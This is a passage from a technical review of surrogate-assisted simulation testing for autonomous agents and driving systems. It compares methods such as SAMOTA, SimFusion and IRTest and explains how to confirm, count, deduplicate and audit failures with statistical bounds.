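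*Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) presents SAMOTA, a tool for testing driving systems that have to meet several safety requirements at once. For each requirement not yet violated, SAMOTA searches its surrogates for candidate scenarios and runs the one with the worst prediction and the one with the most uncertain prediction. It adds the results to the surrogates' training data. Between these rounds, it fits smaller surrogates to clusters of the worst scenarios so far and searches each cluster for worse ones. On Pylot, a driving system made up of several neural networks, SAMOTA found more violations in a detailed simulator than random testing and searches without a surrogate did.

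Running uncertain candidates can uncover failures that the surrogate would have missed, though it lowers the confirmation rate for a while because many of these candidates pass. It can't uncover failures where the surrogate wrongly predicts a pass with low uncertainty. This can happen when models trained on the same log share a mistake, because their agreement is then taken for certainty.

A tester can also choose a varied set of scenarios without predicting their outcomes. GenClu, the tool presented in *On the Benefits of Semi-Supervised Test Case Generation for Simulation Models* (Ling and Menzies, 2023), generates random tests, groups those with similar inputs and runs one test from each group. On five simulation models of control systems, it finished in minutes, while SAMOTA took hours, and its tests were at least as good at exposing faults that Ling and Menzies had planted in the models.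 Planted faults in control software may be easier to reach than the rare failures of a trained agent. Still, an elaborate surrogate should have to outperform a method this simple. GenClu misses a failing scenario if the test it runs from the same group passes.

### Skipping the run when the prediction is clear

All the rules so far use real runs to confirm failures. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) accept some predictions without a real run. Their surrogate predicts a number F, which is zero or more if the system passes and negative if it fails. If the typical prediction error is e, the true value probably lies between F − e and F + e. The tester accepts the prediction if this whole range is on one side of zero. Otherwise, the tester runs the system and adds the result to the surrogate's training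 data.

This makes sense for Jodat and colleagues, who wanted a simple rule describing when a system fails. Learning such a rule takes a large number of labelled tests, and a few wrong labels do little harm. For an aircraft autopilot that should reach a set altitude within 500 seconds, they learned that it fails if the nose points steeply down and the throttle is almost closed for the first 300 seconds. No autopilot could climb under those conditions, so the failure comes from an invalid test. (Jodat and colleagues call such failures "spurious", whereas Menghi and colleagues use the word for violations that occur only in the surrogate.)

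Jodat and colleagues collect the initial data from real runs, spending half of this starting budget on random tests. If few of those tests fail, the team creates and runs new ones that lie between known failures. They also train several surrogates side by side and use whichever is currently the most accurate. Switching between surrogates gave data sets at least 33% larger and at least 28% more accurate than using any one surrogate alone. The resulting rules predicted the verdict correctly for 83% of tests on average, with a precision of 72% and a recall of 88%. *Machine-learning-Assisted Test Generation to Characterize Failures for Cyber-physical Systems* (Chandar, 2023), a thesis from the same project, reports that accuracy improved on random testing by 16.9% when the final model was a set of rules, but by only 7.1% when it was a decision tree.

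How often an accepted prediction is wrong depends on e. In the version of the rule that Sorokin and colleagues later tested, e is the mean absolute error on held-out runs, which is about 0.8σ if the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The least certain predictions that the rule accepts, those exactly e from the threshold, are then wrong about 21% of the time. Predictions further from the threshold are wrong less often.

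This could go worse with the drone surrogate that Shrinah and colleagues built. Its typical error on familiar layouts gives an e of about 0.4 metres, so the interval rule would send predicted clearances between 1.1 and 1.9 metres to the simulator and accept the other predictions without a run. If the tester kept that e on the mission where the error was nearly three times as large, a scenario with a predicted clearance of 1.9 metres would be critical about 39% of the time, but the rule would accept it as a pass.

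This rule relies most heavily on the surrogate's accuracy because the tester uses its predictions as final verdicts, so the results can contain both false positives and missed failures. A tester who needs confirmed failures can remove the false positives by accepting only predicted passes and running all other scenarios in the real environment.

### Predicting when a cheap simulator is enough

In SimFusion, Sorokin and colleagues use a classifier to predict whether a simple simulator and a detailed one will give the same verdict, rather than whether the car will crash. A scenario runs in the simple simulator if the estimated probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise. A genetic algorithm then uses the results from both to produce the next scenarios. After the search, the detailed simulator re-runs every failure that came from the simple one, which removes the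 false positives. A check on a sample of passes showed that the method still misses some failures.

Sorokin and colleagues argue that agreement is easier to predict than the behaviour of a whole driving system. That seems plausible, and running the actual driving software in the simple simulator also helps.

SimFusion was tested on two driving stacks, meaning complete sets of driving software. Autoware Mini had to brake for a pedestrian and react to a car cutting in, and FrenetiX had to change lanes on a motorway. Three comparison methods used the same genetic algorithm: one with Jodat and colleagues' interval rule, one with only the detailed simulator, and one with only the simple simulator. Each method had six runs per scenario. Search time was the same for all methods and ranged from 2.5 to 6 hours across scenarios. The experiments took more than 27,000 simulations and about 480 hours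 of computation. The table gives the mean number of confirmed failures per run.

| | SimFusion | Surrogate with interval rule | Detailed simulator only | Simple simulator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 247 | 164 | 76 | 17 |
| Cut-in | 177 | 88 | 129 | 0 |
| Lane change | 44 | 37 | 16 | 6 |
| Mean of the three | 156 | 96 | 74 | 8 |

In the cut-in scenario, the search did worse with a surrogate than without one. The surrogate let the search evaluate 825 candidates per run, compared with 320 using the detailed simulator alone, but only 10% of them became confirmed failures, compared with 40% without the surrogate. This is probably because the genetic algorithm builds new scenarios from the old ones that look most dangerous, and it treats an accepted prediction like a real result. If the prediction is wrong, the algorithm builds the next generation from a harmless scenario,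 and no real run corrects the error. Confirmed failures ranged from 15 in the worst run to 125 in the best.

The emergency braking results are harder to explain. The surrogate found 164 failures and the detailed simulator alone found 76, although the surrogate evaluated slightly fewer candidates (310 against 360). It can't have saved much time by skipping runs, so the gain must have come from something else. The surrogate's failures were also much alike. When Sorokin and colleagues grouped all failures by features such as speed and distance, the surrogate's fell into only 11% of the groups, while the detailed simulator's covered 60% and SimFusion's covered 94%. A tester who wants to know the different ways a car can fail would have learned more from the detailed simulator's 76 failures than from the surrogate's 164.

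SimFusion's classifier accounts for only part of its improvement over the detailed simulator alone. In another experiment, Sorokin and colleagues compared SimFusion with picking the simulator for each candidate at random. SimFusion found only 17% more failures on Autoware Mini and 22% more on FrenetiX. If those runs are comparable with the ones in the table, random choice would have found about 36 failures in the lane-change scenario, against 16 for the detailed simulator alone and 44 for SimFusion. On that assumption, about 70% of the improvement on both driving stacks came from mixing the two simulators, which random choice also does. The figures support attributing only the remaining 30% to learning where the detailed simulator is needed, which Sorokin and colleagues conclude is the source of the gains.

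The reduction in detailed simulations is moderate. SimFusion ran 31% fewer of them than the search that used only detailed simulations, and it still sent about 62% of its candidates to the detailed simulator.

Training the classifier also takes time. Sorokin and colleagues collected 592 scenarios that had run in both simulators, which took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini, more than twice as long as one three-hour search. In the braking scenario, SimFusion found a confirmed failure every 44 seconds on average. Spreading the 7.4 hours over six searches raises that to 62 seconds, compared with 99 for the surrogate including its own training. If only one search is needed, the figure rises to about 152 seconds, slower than the 142 seconds for the detailed simulator alone, which needed no preparation. None of these figures includes the time for re-running failures after the search. SimFusion therefore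 saves time when a team tests repeatedly with the same pair of simulators, provided the classifier stays accurate as the driving software changes.

### The bias from running only flagged scenarios

Refitting a surrogate on real results can make false positives rarer without revealing the failures it misses, because only high-scoring scenarios get a real run. Suppose the parking surrogate gives high scores to layouts with a car beside the goal slot and low scores to layouts where the agent has to drive a long way. All the real runs go to crowded slots. One real run is enough to correct a false positive, and refitting makes the surrogate better at predicting which crowded slots the agent can manage. If the agent also fails on some long approaches, the surrogate never gets the data to correct its predictions there.

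The interval rule also leaves some wrong predictions unchecked. It runs only scenarios with predictions near the threshold, so it never tests a prediction that falls far on the wrong side in the real environment.

A simple remedy is to choose some of the runs at random. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this in a method called IRTest. IRTest starts with a surrogate trained on a different agent, such as another version of the one under test, and retrains it after every 5,000 real runs. A share ε of the runs uses scenarios drawn at random from the operating distribution. For each of the other runs, IRTest keeps drawing scenarios until the surrogate scores one above 0.5.

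They tried this in three simulated tasks. Three predators have to catch a prey, three agents have to reach landmarks without colliding, and a two-legged walker has to cross pits and stumps. The table shows the surrogate's recall and precision, in that order, on a separate set of 200,000 labelled tests.

| | Predators | Landmarks | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 56%, 6% | 37%, 14% | 41%, 17% |
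| After 150,000 runs, none random | 10%, 35% | 40%, 77% | 4%, 30% |
| After 150,000 runs, 20% random | 24%, 25% | 51%, 64% | 27%, 35% |
| After 150,000 runs, 50% random | 42%, 15% | 67%, 47% | 45%, 23% |

Without random runs, the walker's surrogate ended up flagging only 4% of the real failures, a tenth of the share it flagged before it had any results from the real agent. The average precision of its ranking, a measure of the area under the precision–recall curve, rose from 0.18 to 0.23 after 25,000 runs and then fell to 0.20 by 150,000. When 20% of the runs were random, it kept rising and reached 0.27. Random runs mattered much less in the landmark task, where recall rose slightly even without them, perhaps because the flagged scenarios were already varied enough.

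Most random runs pass, so they take up testing time without revealing a failure. Yang and colleagues got the best overall results with a random share of 20% and recommend a moderate value. They also point out that, with any share above zero, the method will eventually reach every kind of failure. For rare failures, though, this can take more runs than is practical.

Even with random runs included, the data contain far too many flagged scenarios. Yang and colleagues correct for this with importance weights, which make each result count in proportion to how common such scenarios are in use. If the surrogate flags a share P of the operating distribution, the weights are

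flagged scenario: 1 / (ε + (1 − ε)/P)

unflagged scenario: 1/ε

For example, let ε be 20% and P be 2%. Of 1,000 real runs, about 804 will be on flagged scenarios and 196 on unflagged ones. Each flagged result gets a weight of about 0.025 and each unflagged one a weight of 5. The weighted totals are 20 and 980, so flagged scenarios again make up 2% of the data. If ε were zero, the weight for unflagged scenarios would be infinite, because none of them would be run and weighting can't make up for missing results.

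The weights belong to IRTest's version for smaller budgets. Retraining a whole neural network takes a lot of data, so this version combines three existing surrogates and mainly adjusts how much each contributes:

f(s) = α₁f₁(s) + α₂f₂(s) + α₃f₃(s)

The α's are never negative and add up to 1. After 10,000 runs, the combination had an average precision of 0.146, 0.541 and 0.223 in the three tasks, compared with 0.104, 0.213 and 0.208 for the retrained network.

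This comparison favors the combination because one of the three surrogates had learned from the agent under test, so IRTest mostly had to find out which one. A tester without such a surrogate should expect a smaller benefit. The results still show how much it matters to correct for the skewed sample. With 5% random runs and importance weights, the share given to the right surrogate rose from a third to between 93% and 100% by the end of testing. Without the weights, it reached only 45% to 59%.

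A budget of 10,000 runs is also large unless the simulator is very fast. The runs would take 83 hours at 30 seconds each, and about a year and seven months on the satellite model. With a budget of 50 real runs, choosing 20% at random gives 10 random runs. If the agent fails in 1.4% of scenarios, those 10 have only a 13% chance of including a failure, and 10 passes will hardly change the surrogate. In a campaign that small, random runs are worth doing mainly if the tester keeps the results and adds to them in later campaigns.

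### Matching the rule to the cost of a run

None of these studies compares all the rules on the same agent, so the choice of rule rests partly on how each one works. The length of a run matters most. If runs are short and can go in parallel, it is reasonable to search the surrogate once and confirm all the predicted failures at the end, but when a run takes an hour or more, it makes more sense to refit the surrogate after each result. The purpose of the testing matters next, because a rule that is good at finding one violation may be poor at finding many different ones.

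| Rule | The tester relies on the surrogate for | Errors that remain | Suitable run cost | Suitable purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the top scores at the end (Indago, DREAMTEST) | Ranking scenarios | Missed failures with low scores | Seconds to minutes, in parallel | A list of confirmed failures |
| Refit after each false positive (ARIsTEO) | Locating one violation at a time | Missed failures in areas the search never reaches | An hour or more | Finding out whether a requirement can fail |
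| Run the worst and the most uncertain predictions (SAMOTA) | Ranking scenarios and measuring uncertainty | Missed failures with confident predictions | Minutes | Several requirements, or scenarios with little earlier data |
| Skip the run when the prediction is clear (Jodat and colleagues) | The verdict itself, outside the error range | False positives and missed failures | Minutes, when the tester needs thousands of verdicts | Rules that describe when a system fails |
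| Use the cheap simulator when agreement is likely (SimFusion) | Deciding which simulator to use | Failures that appear only in the detailed simulator | Minutes, with repeated campaigns | Many different confirmed failures |
| Retrain with a share of random runs (IRTest) | Choosing most of the runs | Rare missed failures, until a random run finds them | Seconds or less, with thousands of runs | Adapting an old surrogate to a new agent |

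## Running a confirmation and counting its result

Two testers can run the same list of scenarios and still report different numbers of failures. One may have run every scenario ten times and the other only once, or one may have counted the same crash six times. A count is easier to trust, and to compare with other counts, if the tester works in a fixed order:

1. Fix the agent version, the simulator version, the scenario and the oracle.
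2. Check that the scenario is valid and solvable.
3. Run the agent, more than once if outcomes vary.
4. Turn the runs into a result with a rule chosen in advance.
5. Remove duplicates.
6. Record what another tester would need to reproduce the failure.

### Fixing the test in advance

The confirmation run should use the version of the agent that the tester wants to judge, with the random actions of training switched off. The training log can't replace this run, since many of its failures came from earlier versions. The simulator's version and settings matter too, because a small change in the physics can change whether a borderline scenario fails. Rounding the starting values can have the same effect. In Humanoid, these values vary so little that a pose saved to two decimal places is probably different from the original.

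The oracle needs the most care, because a tester can change it without noticing. If one wheel of the car touches the verge, a tester who hopes to find failures, and who decides what counts as one after watching the run, will probably say the car left the road. Biagiola and Tonella's rule for Humanoid requires no such judgment. The robot fails if the height of its abdomen goes outside the range from 1 to 2 within 300 steps, and passes otherwise. The rule is lenient, since a robot that topples at step 301 passes, but every tester who applies it to the same run will reach the same verdict.

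### Valid and solvable scenarios

Validity rules are quick to check without running anything. In Driving, a road must begin and end with a straight stretch, and it may not cross itself or contain a turn sharper than 170 degrees. It also needs at least three curves, including one of 120 degrees or more, but that rule keeps the roads from being too easy.

Such rules catch only the problems that someone thought of. A scenario can obey them all and still be impossible to complete, and a crash in such a scenario isn't evidence of a fault in the agent. If the agent passes, the scenario is solvable, so a tester can run any slow check for solvability only on the scenarios that the agent fails.

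Biagiola and Tonella checked whether failures were avoidable by training their agents further on every failing scenario that any of their search methods had found. All three agents learned to complete these scenarios. This is good evidence that the failures were avoidable, because the retrained agents have the same sensors and controls as the ones under test. A negative result would have been harder to interpret, since the scenario might be impossible or the extra training too short.

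*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that compares the agent with a planner. The planner has the same actions as the agent but no access to what the agent has learned. It tries sequences of actions in the simulator, backs up when one ends in a crash, and stops when it reaches the goal or runs out of options. If it finds no plan, a breadth-first search, which tries shorter sequences before longer ones, checks whether the task is impossible. AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the planner succeeds where the agent failed, and to the scenario if no plan exists.

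Counting every failed run can greatly overstate an agent's mistakes, because some scenarios have no solution. In a task called Lava, the agent has to cross a grid without stepping on lava. AIProbe generated 10,000 scenarios at a time, and on average about 6,815 of them had no solution. The standard agent solved all the others, so a tester who counted every failed run would have reported about 6,815 failures by an agent that had made no mistakes. In a three-agent landmark task like the one Yang and colleagues used, the planner found 48 impossible scenarios, and the agents failed in 98 of the possible ones, so about a third of the failures were unavoidable.

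However, the planner often can't determine whether a scenario is possible. In Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes, it ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 scenarios. Treating those as impossible would leave out failures that may well be the agent's fault. In a separate comparison with a limit of 30 minutes per scenario, AIProbe's planner classed 817 Flappy Bird scenarios as impossible, while breadth-first search alone classed 20 as impossible and timed out on more of the rest. The planner also requires that the same actions always lead to the same result, so Mehta and colleagues could not use it on a two-legged walker that failed in about 7,880 of 10,000 scenarios. This would also rule it out for Humanoid and Driving, where further training seems the better check.

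A planner can also undo a crash and try again, which no agent can do. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the planner may find a solution in which the car brakes before the pedestrian is visible. This shows that the collision was physically avoidable, but an agent that relies on a camera had no reason to brake that early.

### How many runs to make

One run of a scenario is enough when the simulator gives the same result every time, so Biagiola and Tonella ran each parking scenario once. Their simulators for Humanoid and Driving are non-deterministic, meaning that the same agent can pass a scenario in one run and fail it in the next. They ran each of those scenarios ten times and counted a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of the runs. Their main experiment therefore took 210,000 runs, compared with 30,000 if they had run every scenario once. Xu and colleagues ran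 each proposed scenario once in all three tasks, and they describe the resulting labels and failure counts as noisy. They repeated the whole experiment ten times, which makes the average count less noisy but doesn't identify which scenarios the agent fails consistently.

Let p be the probability that the agent fails a scenario in any one run. A single run then records a failure with probability p. Under the majority rule, the agent has to fail at least six of the ten runs, which happens with probability

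P = Σ C(10, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j = 6, 7, 8, 9, 10

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the ten runs fail.

| Failure probability in one run | Counted after a single run | Counted by a majority of ten | At least one failure in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.01% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 5% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | 85% | over 99.9% |
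| 90% | 90% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The majority rule gives clearer verdicts at both ends of the table, but it leans towards a pass in the middle because a five-five split is not a majority. If each of 50 starting poses makes the robot fall 30% of the time, a tester who runs each pose once will report about 15 confirmed failures, while a tester who uses the majority rule will report about 2. This is partly why Indago's and DREAMTEST's counts for Humanoid can't be compared directly.

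A majority rule makes sense for comparing search methods or for giving engineers failures that they can easily reproduce, but it seems a poor choice for judging safety. Suppose that in some scenario the car hits a pedestrian in one run out of ten. With ten runs per attempt, the majority rule would count this scenario as a failure about once in 7,000 attempts. Otherwise it would record a pass, the same result as for a scenario in which the car never came near anyone. Counting any failure in ten runs would catch the scenario 65% of the time, but would not distinguish it from one in which the car hits the pedestrian every time.

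The tester can avoid both problems by reporting the estimated failure probability, which is the number of failed runs divided by the total number of runs, along with how serious the failures were. One collision in ten runs then stays visible, and readers can apply their own threshold. Ten runs give only a rough estimate. After 3 failures in 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) is about 11% to 60%, and after 30 in 100 it is 22% to 40%. Even ten passes in a row are compatible with a failure probability of up to 26% at the same confidence level.

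If running every scenario ten times takes too long, the tester can run each one once and repeat only the failures. The tester should then estimate the failure rate from the repeats alone. Suppose 100 scenarios each fail 10% of the time. About 10 of them will fail on the first run, and ten more runs of each will produce about one failure per scenario, which matches the true rate. Including the first run gives two failures in eleven, or 18%, which is too high because the tester selected these scenarios for failing that run. This shortcut also misses about 90 of the 100 scenarios, because they pass the first time and are never repeated.

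### Flaky simulators

Software engineers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail when nothing has changed. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of test cases in simulated driving were flaky, depending on the definition of a failing test. A well-trained agent may fail in only 1% or 2% of random scenarios, so flaky scenarios could be as common as failures.

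Mehta and colleagues trace some of the variation in their walking task to small rounding errors that build up in the physics engine. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) discusses possible causes in driving simulators and practical ways to reduce the problem.

Flakiness can also disturb the search for failures, because an unrepresentative result from one run can mislead a randomized search in the same way as a surrogate's wrong prediction. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, used two open-source simulators to study how flakiness affects testing methods that rely on randomized algorithms. They also studied whether machine learning could identify flaky tests with fewer reruns, which would mean far fewer simulations if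 the alternative is ten runs per scenario.

The usual remedy for flaky tests is to discard them, and *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed very few others. One is digital siblings, which runs tests in two simulators and prioritizes those with the same outcome in both, on the assumption that these results are less likely to be flaky.

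Discarding scenarios whose results differ between runs is reasonable when building a training set, but in a confirmation it removes scenarios that the agent barely handles, including some of the rare serious failures that a majority rule also misses. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024), a paper on ordinary software, warns that flaky tests can also detect real defects, so developers cannot ignore their failures entirely.

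Rerunning doesn't always expose a flaky test. *230,439 Test Failures Later* cites earlier work in which roughly half of the flaky tests in a data set failed every time when rerun on their own. Something similar could happen in a simulator if a faulty setting makes the car's brakes too weak. The agent may fail ten times out of ten, and repeating the test on the same machine will only make the result look more reliable. Running it on a fresh installation or a colleague's computer is more likely to reveal the fault. *SensoDat* (2024), a set of sensor recordings from simulated self-driving cars, is useful because other researchers can rerun its tests and compare the results.

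### Replays of old failures

Some confirmed failures may be ones the tester already had. This is especially likely when a search starts from the failures in the training log, because it can return them unchanged. This happened in Driving when Xu and colleagues' genetic algorithm was guided by the averaged world models. The car actually failed on an average of 36.8 of the 50 proposed roads, a confirmation rate of 74%, but 33.0 of those failures were exact replays of failures in the log and only 3.8 were new.

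Xu and colleagues don't count a failure if all its values match those of a recorded failure after rounding to four decimal places. They point out that earlier evaluations counted every failure. Indago's best settings also start from recorded failures, so an unknown share of its confirmed failures, including the 42 in 100 for Driving, may be replays of those failures. A replay is still useful because it shows that the finished agent fails on a road where an earlier version failed. It belongs in a list of known failures to re-run after every update.

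Exact matching catches only the most obvious duplicates. If the search changes one bend by a thousandth of a degree, the road counts as new even if the car leaves it at the same spot.

### Counting different kinds of failure

Both groups find near copies by comparing what the agent did in the failed runs. They turn each run into a time series, such as the car's position in Parking or the height of the robot's torso in Humanoid, and pad the shorter series with zeros so that all have the same length. They then use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the series into k clusters of similar behaviour.

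Biagiola and Tonella describe a set of failures by its coverage, which is the share of groups that contain at least one of them, and by its entropy, which measures how evenly the failures are spread:

entropy = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + … + q_k log₂ q_k) / log₂ k

Here q₁ is the share of failures in group 1, and so on. Empty groups add nothing. Entropy is 0 if all the failures are in one group and 1 (or 100%) if every group has an equal share.

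By these measures, the search that finds the most failures isn't always the most informative. In Parking, the 27 failures from Indago's genetic algorithm had a coverage of 52% and an entropy of 29%, while the 13 from hill climbing had a coverage of 66% and an entropy of 59%. When Biagiola and Tonella grouped the starting conditions instead of the behaviour, entropy differed even more, at 2% for the genetic algorithm and 93% for hill climbing.

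These percentages depend heavily on k, the number of groups. Biagiola and Tonella chose k with the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each item is to its own group than to the nearest other group. They accepted a larger k only if it improved the score by at least 20%, which favours a small number of groups. For parking scenarios grouped by starting conditions, one of the methods they compared had a coverage of 50% and an entropy of 0. Zero entropy means that all its failures were in one group, so 50% coverage means that there were only two groups. The 93% for hill climbing therefore means that its failures were split fairly evenly between two broad kinds of scenario.

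Xu and colleagues report coverage for every k from 2 to 40. The order of the methods can change with k. In Driving, when each surrogate ranked new roads, several simpler surrogates covered more groups than the world model at small k, but the world model led at larger k. The search that replayed so many old roads also did poorly on coverage, with its new failures falling into an average of 1.1 groups, compared with 4.8 for those found by ranking new roads.

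A group of similar runs is only a proxy for a distinct fault or root cause, which is how Xu and colleagues describe their clusters. A car might hit the vehicle on its left in one run and the vehicle on its right in another because the agent misjudges the car's width in both. Two cars that follow the same path to the same crash may also land in different groups if one drives more slowly.

A search can also aim for variety from the start. Indago-Nexus, presented in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, rates each candidate on its failure score from the surrogate and its distance from the scenarios already selected. These aims can conflict, since the highest-scoring candidates are often close together. The algorithm therefore keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures, then selects either the one with the highest failure score or the one that best balances the two.

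In Parking, Indago-Nexus found a median of 10 failures of 7 distinct kinds per run, while Indago's genetic algorithm found 14.5 failures of 5 kinds. In Driving, Indago-Nexus found 5.5 kinds to Indago's 3, and in Humanoid both found one. The search measures the distance between starting conditions, while distinct failures are counted by clustering the agent's behaviour, so the gains are not simply built into the method. The Driving result is uncertain, however, because the middle half of the 50 runs spanned a range of 6 kinds, which is wider than the median itself. The total number of failures is also a poor measure of their variety in Driving, where one setting of Indago-Nexus found 50 failures of 6 kinds and another found 31 of 5 kinds.

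### The confirmation record

After the agent changes, someone will want to know whether an old failure is still there, and an entry that reads only "scenario 17: failed" won't help them much. The table lists the information a second tester would need, with an invented example from Driving.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | Final version after 1,000,000 training steps, with the file's checksum; training randomness off |
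| Simulator | Name, version, settings and the computer used |
| Scenario | All 24 values at full precision |
| Oracle | Fail if the car leaves the road, pass if it crosses the end line |
| Reason for choosing the scenario | Ranked 12th of 3,000 by the surrogate, with a score of 0.91 |
| Validity and solvability | Obeys the road rules; the agent completed it after further training |
| Counting rule, set in advance | Ten runs, report the share that fail |
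| Result of every run | Failed in runs 2, 5 and 9; random seeds and full recordings attached |
| Estimated failure probability | 30% (95% interval 11% to 60%) |
| Severity | Left the road at low speed, no collision |
| Duplicates | No match in the training log; same behaviour group as failures 4 and 31, with k = 8 |

The recordings matter most in a non-deterministic simulator, where the same random seed may not reproduce the crash. With a recording, the second tester can at least see what happened and judge whether a new failure looks like the old one.

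The tester should fill in the same entries for scenarios that pass, because the confirmation rate is a share of all the scenarios submitted and nobody can check it from a list of failures alone. The reason for choosing each scenario also matters, because a failure on the surrogate's 12th choice out of 3,000 provides little evidence about how often the agent fails in use, unlike a failure on a road drawn at random.

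## Looking for failures the surrogate missed

Confirmation runs remove false positives from the results, but they don't find failures the surrogate missed, because nobody runs the scenarios it predicts will pass.

The drone tests by Shrinah and colleagues show how well confirmation removes false positives. For the 2024 rules of a drone-testing competition, they simulated 600 layouts that their surrogate had selected, and about 38% were critical. They submitted 228 of those. Sixty of the submitted layouts, chosen at random, were flown three more times each, and 53 were critical again when judged by average clearance. Confirmation raised the share of real failures on the list from about 38% to 88%. The study gives no matching figure for missed failures because its test campaigns simulated only layouts that the surrogate had selected.

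In the earlier example of 1,000 parking scenarios, running the 17 that the surrogate flagged confirms four failures. The surrogate missed 20 others, but the tester's results would be the same if it had missed 2 or 100.

### Surrogates chosen for precision

A tester can make this problem worse by choosing a surrogate with low recall. Biagiola and Tonella required their classifiers to have a recall of at least 10%, which allows a classifier to miss nine failures for every one it flags. The classifiers they chose missed about five failures for every one they flagged in Parking, seven in Driving and one in Humanoid.

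Trading recall for precision is reasonable when a search only has to find some failures, because a confirmed failure is real no matter how many others exist. But it is unsafe to conclude from such a search that few failures remain.

Ranking scenarios without a threshold also misses failures. Xu and colleagues used ten averaged world models to rank 3,000 new parking scenarios, and running the top 50 confirmed 6.6 new failures on average. Random testing found 0.5 failures in 50 runs. That rate is only a rough estimate, but it implies about 30 failures in the pool, so more than 20 were probably among the 2,950 scenarios they did not run.

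### The audit sample

To look for missed failures, the tester has to run some scenarios that the surrogate predicts will pass. A random selection of these is called an audit sample. To build one, the tester draws scenarios from the operating distribution, scores them with the surrogate, and picks at random from those predicted to pass. The tester judges these runs with the same oracle as the confirmation runs and reports the number of failures with a confidence interval.

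When a genetic algorithm starts from old failures, most of the thousands of low-scoring candidates it leaves behind resemble those failures. Auditing a sample of them would be convenient, but the results wouldn't represent the scenarios the agent will meet in use.

Let m be the share of predicted passes that actually fail. The chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − m)ⁿ. After an audit with no failures, the 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance is 5%:

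m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Runs, all of which pass | 95% upper bound on m | Time at 30 seconds per run | Time at 84 minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 25 minutes | 3 days |
| 100 | 3.0% | 50 minutes | 6 days |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.5 hours | 17.5 days |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 8.3 hours | 58 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 25 hours | 175 days |

The last column uses the run time of the satellite model that Menghi and colleagues tested. For a system that slow, establishing even a 1% bound takes more than two weeks of simulation on one machine.

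The same formula gives the number of runs needed for a good chance of seeing at least one missed failure. Suppose the agent fails in 1.4% of scenarios, and the surrogate flags 4 in every 14 of those failures along with 5% of the passing scenarios. Then 1.06% of the predicted passes are failures. For a 95% chance of finding one, the tester needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0106) ≈ 281 runs

A small audit of 50 runs has only a 41% chance of finding at least one missed failure, even though the surrogate misses most of the failures.

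An audit of 300 runs without a failure is also weaker evidence when the agent rarely fails. If the agent fails in 1.4% of all scenarios, the audit can't rule out that m is 1%, which would mean the surrogate has missed about 70% of the failures. To show that the surrogate misses no more than a tenth of them, the tester would need about 2,100 runs without a failure.

If the audit does find failures, the tester reports a range instead of an upper bound. Three failures in 300 runs give an estimated failure rate of 1%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.3% to 2.9%.

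These figures hold only if the runs are independent. Thirty scenarios run ten times each don't count as 300 independent runs, because repeats of a scenario tend to have the same outcome. In a non-deterministic simulator, running 300 different scenarios once each gives the most precise estimate of the average failure probability for that number of runs, though it can't show which scenarios fail consistently. The tester also has to choose the number of runs in advance, because continuing until the result looks good produces a bound that is too low. If the developers retrain the agent to fix the failures, the new version needs a new audit.

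### Missed failures in SimFusion

Sorokin and colleagues did this kind of check on SimFusion, which uses a simple simulator's result when it predicts that a detailed simulator would give the same one. They took a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator and ran them in the detailed one. In the emergency-braking scenario, 20% of the sampled tests failed, compared with 16% in the lane-change scenario, which used the FrenetiX driving software.

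The percentages are hard to interpret without the sample sizes, which aren't reported. Two failures in 10 tests and 40 in 200 are both 20%, but the 95% interval is 6% to 51% for the smaller sample and 15% to 26% for the larger one.

Taken at face value, the percentages are high, because SimFusion used the simple simulator only where it estimated a more than 80% chance of agreement. If those estimates were accurate, well under 20% of the accepted verdicts should have been wrong, since many of the estimates must have been higher than the minimum. The classifier was probably overconfident in the braking scenario, unless a small sample produced the high percentages by chance.

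SimFusion found most of the failures among its own candidates. In the braking scenario, about 168 candidates per search ran only in the simple simulator at first. If a fifth of them were missed failures, SimFusion missed at most 34 per search, compared with the 247 it confirmed. The same calculation for lane changes gives at most 10 missed and 44 confirmed. However, a tester who treated a pass in the simple simulator as evidence of safety would have been wrong about once in every five or six cases.

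Without the classifier, the simple simulator would have been far worse. In the scenarios that Sorokin and colleagues ran in both simulators, it flagged at most about a quarter of the failures that occurred in the detailed one. (The text and a footnote of the paper disagree on whether missed failures or false alarms were more common, so the true share could be much lower.)

### Where missed failures gather

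Some missed failures come from stale labels in the training log. By Xu and colleagues' counts, about 30% of the final agent's failures in the re-run Parking scenarios had been logged as passes, as had 57% in Humanoid and 44% in Driving. A surrogate that reproduced the log perfectly would miss all the failures logged as passes, including those where the label changed by chance, since the agent still sometimes fails those scenarios.

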